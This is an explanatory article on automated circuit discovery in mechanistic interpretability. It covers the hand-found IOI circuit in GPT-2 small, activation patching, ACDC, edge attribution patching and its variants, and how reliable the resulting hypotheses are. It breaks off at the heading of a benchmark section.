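# Automated methods for generating candidate mechanistic hypotheses in neural network interpretability

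## What a candidate mechanistic hypothesis is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Developers design a network's training procedure but do not specify what the network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers have to work that out afterwards. At first they did so almost entirely by hand, one behaviour at a time. More recently they have given parts of the job to search algorithms and language models, which can produce claims about a network's internals faster than people can check them.

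A *candidate hypothesis* is a claim about a neural network's internals that some method has proposed but no independent test has checked. The *subject model* is the network under study, and an *explainer model* is a language model that writes claims about it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

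In between, each token position carries a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and every layer adds something to it. Barez and colleagues write the update for one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as:

stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the initial encoding and everything the layers added. That makes it meaningful to ask what one part contributed.

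Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each current and earlier token (how strongly it "attends" to that token), reads from the stream at those positions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a larger set of units, called *neurons*, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. Here a *component* means an attention head or an MLP layer, and an *activation* means the numbers that a component or layer produces on a given input.

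Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is *superposition*. A layer with 1,000 neurons might encode 10,000 properties by giving each property its own pattern across many neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each property separately. Whatever the cause, researchers now often look for *features*, which are properties that the model represents internally, whether or not they line up with single neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to find features by rewriting activations as sums of a few learned directions.

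### One sentence and its corrupted twin

The standard teaching example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: output the name that appears only once.

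Wang and colleagues measured success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This *logit difference* averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The choice of metric matters even on a task this small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, presumably because it required the right name to be more probable than every other token.

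One way to find out which components produce the answer is *ablation*, which means overwriting a component's activation with something uninformative and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they switched to average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information that a name stands in a given position, but remove which name it is and whether it occurs twice.

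*Activation patching* is more precise, because it replaces an activation with its value from another, carefully chosen input. For the IOI sentence a suitable corrupted twin is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer flips to "John". As Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, the procedure takes three runs:

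1. Run the model on the original sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted twin and record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run it on the twin again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the original sentence, and record the logit difference once more.

The effect of the component is then

(patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

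where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. Suppose the original sentence gives +3.5 and the twin −3.5. If patching one head lifts the twin's score to 0, the head has an effect of 3.5/7, or 0.5: restoring it alone recovers half of the gap.

Such a number needs careful reading. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here should be completed with a name, so patching will not reveal a head that only makes names in general more likely. A patch that damages the model indiscriminately can also look like a success, because it can lower the logit of the wrong name.

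Copying original activations into the corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the original run shows which are necessary for it. If a task requires both heads A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the task. If either head is enough, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the computation.

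### A circuit found by hand

Wang and colleagues used these tools to propose a *circuit*, a subset of components and the connections (*edges*) between them that carries out the task. Working backwards from the output, they looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. To do this they introduced *path patching*, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to a chosen target. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

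| Class | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | At the last token, steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
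| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Separate experiments supported many of these roles. For example, to check that the name movers copy names, the team computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

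The team did not expect to find the backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Someone who had run only that ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

The main test of the circuit was its *faithfulness*, which means how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. For an explanation in words, faithfulness means how well the text matches what the model computes. With the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. That is impressive, but the team left every MLP layer intact, and the model cannot do the task without them. A version of the circuit with half as many heads scored about as well.

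Wang and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce the performance of both equally. Random removals had roughly equal effects. But when they searched for the removals that affected the two most differently, they found sets of heads for which the circuit's logit difference and the model's were as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the whole effect.

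This circuit remains the usual model of a worked-out mechanistic claim, and it shows how much work such a claim takes. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Patching heads one at a time would not have been enough to find it, since Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they did so with the corrupted twin. Finding the rest took path patching and extensive study of attention patterns. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such circuit analyses have typically taken several researchers and substantial time.

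All that work explained how the model predicts one word in one type of sentence, and the model was far smaller than those in current use. Wang and colleagues also took an initial look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Some of the heads that directly affected its output attended to neither name, so the explanation did not carry over unchanged. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is even harder to explain.

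Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, divide the manual workflow into three steps: choose a task with a dataset and a metric, choose which kinds of component to consider, and patch to find the components that matter. The first well-known attempt at automation, which removes connections one at a time, automated only the patching. People still had to work out what each remaining head does.

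### Location, representation and mechanism

The IOI circuit bundles together claims of different strength, and automated methods often deliver only one kind.

A *location* claim is a claim that a particular part of the network matters, such as "Head 9.9 contributes to the IOI answer" (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Ablation or patching can test this claim directly, but the claim does not specify what the head does.

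A *representation* claim is that a unit stands for something. Wang and colleagues proposed that the output of the S-inhibition heads encodes the position of the first "John" and, more weakly, the name itself. They tested this by building sentences that varied the two signals separately, and patching the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is the position signal (1 if original, −1 if inverted) and T is the name signal (1 if original, 0 if random, −1 if inverted). With both signals inverted, it dropped to −3.16, and the model favoured "John". This is much better evidence than a correlation between activations and position, because a head's output might contain information that no later component uses.

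A *mechanism* claim is that something one part does causes something else. For example, the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of "John", which lowers the name movers' attention to that position, so the name movers copy "Mary". Each link needs its own check. To check the middle link, the team corrupted only what the S-inhibition heads send to the part of the name movers that determines where they attend. The name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John", and the logit difference fell.

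Evidence for a weaker claim may not support a stronger one. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in activation space that seemed to encode a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. A perpendicular direction in the same subspace produced the same change. The intervention therefore changed the behaviour as expected but did not show that the feature's direction was responsible.

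Expert-written labels can fail in a similar way. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head in another small model, Pythia-160M. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### From candidate to verified

*Verification* means a test that a candidate hypothesis could fail and that was not used to produce it. It is usually an intervention on the subject model or a check on new data. Heimersheim and Nanda make much the same distinction between exploratory patching, which sweeps over components to generate ideas, and confirmatory patching, which tests a proposed circuit on a wider range of prompts.

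Wang and colleagues, for example, tested a prediction that could have failed. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting that "John" occurs twice, then mentioning "Mary" twice as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, which limits how much the result proves about the individual heads.

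The 87% faithfulness score is weaker evidence because it was measured on the same kind of sentence the team used to find the circuit. Automated search makes this problem worse, because when a program scores a thousand circuits and returns the best one, that circuit's score will be high partly by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this point about automated circuit discovery, where methods scan many candidates and keep refining them based on earlier results.

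A search can also exploit quirks of the score it optimises. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits and rewards them for faithfulness, adds three checks to address this risk: whether the circuit contains the heads that people found by hand, whether removing it from the full model destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of the same size fails.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that existing search methods had found for four tasks, including IOI. Across four search methods, the circuit with the higher score matched the full model's answers on fresh prompts less well than the other circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

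Some disagreement is expected because the score compared whole probability distributions, while the fresh test compared only answers. But search was not the only cause, since the score also misranked circuits that the team made by randomly swapping components in and out of known ones. On a task about comparing years, it ranked 4.4% of pairs in the wrong order when activations from other prompts replaced the disabled parts, and 53.4% when zeros replaced them. With zeros, the circuits wrongly ranked higher matched the correct behaviour about 25 percentage points less often than the circuits they were paired with.

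Even a separate test supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the test's assumptions hold. Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state these assumptions, such as that patching does not activate a normally inactive pathway. In their audit of ten well-known interpretability papers, none had a section stating its assumptions, and eight, including the IOI paper, relied wholly or partly on a validation score instead. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person coded it, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

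## Finding circuits by removing connections one at a time (ACDC)

Researchers found the IOI circuit through a long series of patching experiments, and after each one they had to decide what to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced those decisions with a fixed rule. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), starts from the whole subject model, tries deleting each connection in turn, and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount.

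### What the user supplies

The user starts from a behaviour that the model already shows. One of the paper's main examples is the Greater-Than task: given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with 18 or a higher number. ACDC then needs four things:

- prompts that elicit the behaviour
- corrupted prompts that do not, for example sentences whose first year ends in 01, so that almost any ending makes sense
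- a metric for how far the output has moved
- a threshold, τ, for how much movement justifies keeping a connection

The default metric is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. If the full model gives token t the probability p(t) and the reduced model gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of

p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Unlike the logit difference, it does not require specifying a correct answer.

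### The algorithm

1. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Because every component adds to the residual stream, an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads from it. With each head's three inputs (query, key and value) counted separately, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all activations.
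3. Begin at the output and work backwards. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from later layers.
4. Patch the edge, so that the receiving node gets the sender's corrupted activation. Run the model and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
5. Delete the edge permanently if

   KL(without this edge) − KL(before this test) < τ

   and otherwise restore it. A deleted edge carries its corrupted activation for the rest of the search.
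6. After testing every node's incoming edges, return the edges that remain.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.20. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, ACDC deletes the edge and measures the next increase from 0.23. The rule therefore limits the increase from each deletion but not the total. In one of Conmy and colleagues' runs, with τ at 0.095, the final circuit had a divergence of 1.2, more than twelve times the threshold.

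Each test takes one forward pass (one run of the model on the batch of prompts). *MechRL*, which uses ACDC as a baseline, reports between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour on GPT-2 small: 4,383 for Greater-Than and 11,918 for IOI. These totals are below 32,000, probably because a component that no longer has any path to the output needs no further tests. A coarse IOI run took Conmy and colleagues eight minutes on one data-centre GPU, but some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours. These run times are practical for GPT-2 small, but the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each pass also takes more compute in a larger model.

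### What ACDC recovered

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC missed 194 of them.

On IOI, a run with τ at 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers. Lowering τ to about 0.004 added these heads and several others that the hand analysis had not included.

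Across all thresholds, the team measured how well the method separated the hand-found circuit's edges from the rest. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The easiest task was Docstring, in which a small four-layer model predicts the next argument name in Python documentation.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros |
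|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

In the first column, ACDC beat both of the older pruning methods the team adapted for comparison. The other columns show that the results depend heavily on the settings. The run that found the 68 Greater-Than edges used the task's own metric, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. With that metric, ACDC scored below 0.5 over the full range of thresholds, so the paper's best-known result comes from one good threshold in an otherwise poor setting. The team drew its curves pessimistically between measured points, which lowers such scores.

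Two further tasks used tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced deleted activations with zeros. When it used corrupted activations instead, the AUC was 0.679 on one task and 0.200 on the other. Zeros therefore worked better for the compiled models, although they worked worse for IOI. A user studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to help them choose between the two methods.

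The team also ran a null baseline to test whether each method would find a circuit where none existed. They scrambled a model's weights so that it could no longer do the task, then searched it for circuits that reproduced the original model's output. The two older methods had some success, particularly when they used zeros. Atkinson and Prakash note that ACDC did not, which is some evidence that it is less prone to finding nonexistent circuits.

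### A list of edges

ACDC outputs a subgraph, in effect a list of connections such as "MLP 0 sends to this head". On Greater-Than, one recovered path runs from the first MLP layer through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLP layers. Researchers who had studied the task by hand knew that early components respond to the starting year and later ones raise the scores of higher years, but ACDC's output doesn't include this information.

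The list of edges ACDC returns is a claim about location that depends on the prompts, the corrupted prompts used to fill the gaps, the metric, the threshold τ, and the order in which edges are tested. Removing any listed edge raised the metric by at least τ when that edge was tested. Changing any of these conditions can change the list. On Docstring, a threshold of 0.095 gave 34 edges and a threshold of 0.005 gave 258. With logit difference as the metric for IOI, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit looks like an improvement.

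The choice of prompts matters as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split single tasks into variants, searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from each variant, and tested it on the others. It used a gradient-based search rather than ACDC, but both produce the same kind of output. Circuits from one variant often failed on another, and for some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. A circuit found for IOI may therefore be specific to one sentence template, and Conmy and colleagues' IOI runs used 50 sentences from a single template.

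ACDC's results are also limited by how finely the model is divided into nodes. In the Docstring model, one head does two different jobs at two token positions. ACDC treated the head as a single node in this case, so its output could not show the two jobs separately.

A list of edges can still be a useful starting point. Conmy and colleagues describe a project on a previously unmapped circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete prompts like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". ACDC's graph suggested that information about the name passes through the position of the word "is", where one MLP layer had more incoming edges than any other node. The researchers then examined attention patterns in the unmodified model and ran path patching on the suspected route. Most of the support for the claim came from these checks rather than from the search.

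### Redundant and cancelling edges

Deleting edges one at a time causes a particular error when the model has a spare. Suppose a unit receives signals x and y, each 0 or 1, and computes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

The output, 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), is 1 if either signal is 1, so the unit acts as an OR gate. Both signals are 1 on the prompt of interest. ACDC first tests the edge carrying x by setting its value to 0. The output is 1 − max(0, 1 − 0 − 1), which is still 1, so ACDC removes the edge. It then tests y in the same way. Because x is already 0, the output falls to 0, and ACDC keeps this edge. The resulting circuit includes only the y edge, with no indication that x also fed the gate. If ACDC had tested y first, it would have kept x instead. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with such a gate and got this outcome.

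A better search would not necessarily recover every edge of an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs only one edge from each OR gate, so rewarding both faithfulness and small size favors dropping the others. The paper proposes patching in both directions and comparing the results. Edges found only by corrupting a normal run belong to AND gates, where the task needs every input. Edges found only by restoring activations in a corrupted run belong to OR gates, and edges found both ways contribute additively.

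Real models contain redundant components, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time.

ACDC can also keep edges that the task does not need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which the output is u − v + w, and u, v and w each equal the input x when x is positive. Zeroing u gives 0, zeroing v gives 2x, and zeroing w gives 0, so a one-at-a-time search keeps all three. But w alone would be enough, because u and v cancel. ACDC's list therefore does not prove that the task needs every edge on it, and an edge's absence is only weak evidence that the model does not use it.

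### Hand-found circuits as a scoring standard

Atkinson and Prakash argue that ACDC was influential more because it framed circuit discovery as a search problem, with methods scored against circuits that researchers had already found by hand, than because of its algorithm. Many later papers adopted this way of scoring methods, although Conmy and colleagues themselves warned that the hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

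The published analyses mostly named heads, so researchers had to turn them into lists of edges, and a search method's score depends partly on which list it is compared with. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, which gave 1,041 edges. Geng and colleagues count 963 for the same circuit. The two teams' figures are 262 and 235 for Greater-Than, and 37 and 24 for Docstring.

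The Docstring list is also doubtful as an explanation. The researchers who proposed it had no software for testing individual edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37 edges on their own, the average logit difference was −1.6, compared with +0.48 for the full model, so the circuit favoured wrong answers. ACDC's 34-edge circuit was very similar and scored −1.7. The near-perfect AUC on this task therefore shows agreement with a circuit that does not do the task by itself.

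A task can also have more than one good circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under assumptions about local linearity, that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, edges make roughly additive contributions to the output, and there are so many subsets of edges that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. A method that found one of these alternative circuits would score badly against the hand-found circuit even though it had made no mistake.

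Agreement with a hand-found circuit is a reasonable sanity check. Geng and colleagues found, for example, that the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of fresh prompts. But people have worked out circuits for only a handful of simple behaviours, and developers try out new methods on these same behaviours.

### A search policy that carries over to new behaviours

ACDC runs a new search for every behaviour. *MechRL* instead uses reinforcement learning to train one reusable policy, a small neural network that selects which edges to cut. Before the policy is applied, a gradient-based estimate narrows the 32,000 edges to the 3,000 that look most important. At each step, the policy can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop.

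Its reward is the change in the quantity

(1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, target − f)

where k is the number of edges left and f is the faithfulness, scaled so that the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit 0. Cutting 30 edges earns 0.01, while every 0.01 of faithfulness below the target costs 0.05. The policy learns to keep cutting until faithfulness reaches the target and then to stop.

Training covered twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. The frozen policy was then tested on seven behaviours outside the training set, such as subject-verb agreement and completing acronyms. For the six with published circuits, it recovered most or all of the known components, including all 7 for gendered pronouns and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. However, the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLP layers, so a large circuit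 may include many of the right components by chance. Two controls give stronger evidence. Removing the circuit from the full model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero.

Some of the pruning skill seems to transfer. After brief extra training on a new behaviour, the policy's circuits had 290 to 700 edges. Policies trained from scratch for more than twice as long ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times as large.

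The *MechRL* policy does not yet beat ACDC as a practical tool. ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of ten behaviours (211 edges against 1,123 for IOI). The policy needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but its initial training took about 600,000. On the reported averages, it would have to handle roughly a hundred new behaviours before it used fewer passes in total than ACDC. If each new behaviour also needed the extra training, which takes about 40,000 passes, the policy would always use more. The method also misses whatever the first selection step misses. *MechRL* left out induction, the copying of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit for it required a pool of about 16,000 edges.

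### Circuits with proofs

ACDC tests a circuit on a sample of prompts, which doesn't guarantee that the circuit will match the model on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues keep ACDC's loop but replace the test with a proof. They join a copy of the candidate circuit to the full network and give the pair to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs. The loop deletes a component only if the verifier proves that the two outputs stay within a tolerance δ of each other.

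They offer three kinds of guarantee. *Input robustness* means that the circuit stays within δ of the model for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. *Patching robustness* means that the circuit stays within δ for all values the disabled components could take on inputs from such a region, so the result no longer depends on a choice between zeros and averages. *Minimality* concerns the circuit's size. If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the one-at-a-time loop ends with a circuit that would become unfaithful if any group of components were removed, which rules out cancelling pairs like u and v. Ordinary patching does not ensure that adding components preserves faithfulness, but combining the first two guarantees does, under certain conditions on the regions.

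The experiments used four small vision networks. The table compares circuits from ordinary sampling with those from the proof-based search, for input robustness.

| Network's task | Components | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
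| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Photographs of objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |

All of the proof-based circuits were robust, as the method guarantees, and they were only slightly larger. The low figures for sampling show that a circuit that passes on specific inputs can easily fail on nearby ones. But each circuit covered only three images and nearby inputs. The largest network had 72 components to test, compared with GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and the verifier took about 50 minutes per circuit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

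*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that does work on GPT-2 small. The method runs an existing search on many random subsets of the prompts, typically 1,000, and keeps only the edges that the search selects almost every time. With 99.9% confidence, the decision about each certified edge would stay the same if someone added, removed or swapped up to a certain number of prompts. On IOI, the resulting circuits had 58% fewer edges than those from the underlying gradient-based search, with the same accuracy. However, the guarantee covers only stability, so it doesn't rule out errors that the search makes consistently. If ACDC dropped the same input to an OR gate on every subset, the method would certify that this edge lies outside the circuit.

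## Estimating every connection at once (edge attribution patching)

ACDC measures the effect of one edge at a time, so its search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small took almost 12,000 runs of the model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) instead estimates the effect of every edge at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), builds on Nanda's gradient-based shortcut for activation patching.

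### Replacing a patch with a slope

Let e be the activation that an edge carries and L the metric, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge moves e from its value on the original prompt to its value on the corrupted prompt, and the true effect is the resulting change in L. If L changed in a straight line as e moved, the effect would equal the change in e times the slope of L. EAP assumes that it does:

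effect ≈ (e_corrupted − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

The last term is the gradient of the metric, computed on the original prompt. Both factors are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the slope of a function at one point and ignores its curvature.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
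2. Run it on the original prompt, store the activations and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric, the same procedure that computes gradients in training. It gives the slope of the metric with respect to every component's input.
4. Score each edge with the formula, average over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

One backward pass is enough because a component's input is the sum of its incoming edges. A small change to any of those edges changes the sum by the same amount, so they all share one gradient. The number of passes therefore doesn't grow with the number of edges.

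Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, scoring each method on how well it recovered the circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP had the higher AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did on the third. This is strange, since EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs.

EAP's scores approximated the true patching effects poorly. On Docstring, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects, and Syed and colleagues estimate that they were too large by a factor of about two. The worst outliers were edges that start at the token embeddings. EAP's good AUC therefore shows that it ranks many of the edges found by hand highly, but not that it measures their effects well. On IOI, edges from the name movers tended to get large scores, while scores for edges from the S-inhibition heads and the three classes of heads that detect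 the repetition were centred around zero. A short list of top edges can thus miss the earlier steps of the computation.

### Where the slope misleads

Suppose the metric is tanh(a), an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. The activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

- The true effect of patching is tanh(0) − tanh(3), or −0.995.
- The slope at a = 3 is 1 − tanh²(3), or about 0.0099.
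- EAP's estimate is (0 − 3) × 0.0099, or about −0.03.

EAP underestimates the effect by 97% because the curve is almost flat at the point where EAP takes the slope. Anyone ranking edges by this score would discard an edge that controls nearly the whole output. EAP can also overestimate an effect. Starting from a = 0, where the slope is 1, it estimates the effect of restoring the original value as 3, about three times the true effect.

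KL divergence, ACDC's default metric, does not work for edge attribution patching. It compares the patched model with the unpatched one, so on the original prompt it is zero. That is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues had to use each task's own metric instead.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed both problems by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and the original prompt. They call the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens. In the tanh example with five points, the slopes at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 are 0.712, 0.305, 0.104, 0.032 and 0.010. Their average is 0.232, which times −3 gives −0.70. With 50 points the estimate is about −0.97. It approaches the true −0.995 as more points are used, because adding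 up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

For an edge in a transformer, the score is

(e_corrupted − e_original) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂v, summed over k = 1, …, m

where v is the input to the receiving component. For each k, the gradient comes from a run on a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings, k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the original. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so EAP-IG costs about five times as much as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, since the blended prompts have non-zero gradients.

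EAP-IG can be less accurate in a full model than in the tanh example. It blends the embeddings in a straight line, but activations deeper in the model don't necessarily follow one, so the average slope may not give the exact effect even with many steps. A variant, EAP-IG-activations, blends the activations themselves, but the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's when both used the task's own metric, and the largest gaps were on two tasks without a standard hand-found circuit. One was subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits for this task had so many heads with no input that nothing remained after the team removed the disconnected pieces. EAP also gave a low score to the edge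 from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, even though the task requires that edge.

On IOI, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task. Its ranking improved on EAP's mainly among the top 50 or so edges and was no better across the full list.

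### Later variants

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if all the others stayed intact, although extracting a circuit removes thousands of them together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead optimizes all the edges at once. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far its activation is blended from corrupted (0) to original (1). With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the model's output the same with as few edges as possible. A cutoff, such as 0.5, then determines which edges stay in the circuit.

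Training masks for every edge is slow. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (HAP, 2025) first uses EAP to discard low-scoring edges, then trains masks on the rest. The EAP cutoff has to be lenient, because a strict one would remove low-scoring parts that work together, such as the S-inhibition heads.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores each edge separately at each position, whereas the other methods make one decision per edge for the whole sentence, even if the edge matters at only one word. Since prompts differ in length, it first divides them into labelled spans, so that "war" in one Greater-Than prompt lines up with "Black Plague" in another. Pooling the positions hides some information because positive and negative scores cancel. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a loss of 7–13% of the total attribution, which is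 modest, but that check used attribution scores and did not search for position-specific circuits.

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic formula as EAP and takes as much compute, but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the inputs of each layer. In practice, this means running the backward pass while holding certain factors constant, including the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function.

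In the tanh example, the same trick rewrites tanh(a) as a × (tanh(a)/a) and holds the second factor at 0.332. The estimate is then −3 × 0.332, or −0.995, which matches the true effect exactly, but only because the corrupted value is 0. If that value were 1, the estimate would be −0.66 and the true effect −0.23.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 IOI prompt pairs and eight models, scoring whole components rather than edges. RelP improved on ordinary attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 with true patching, compared with 0.956 for RelP.

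### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

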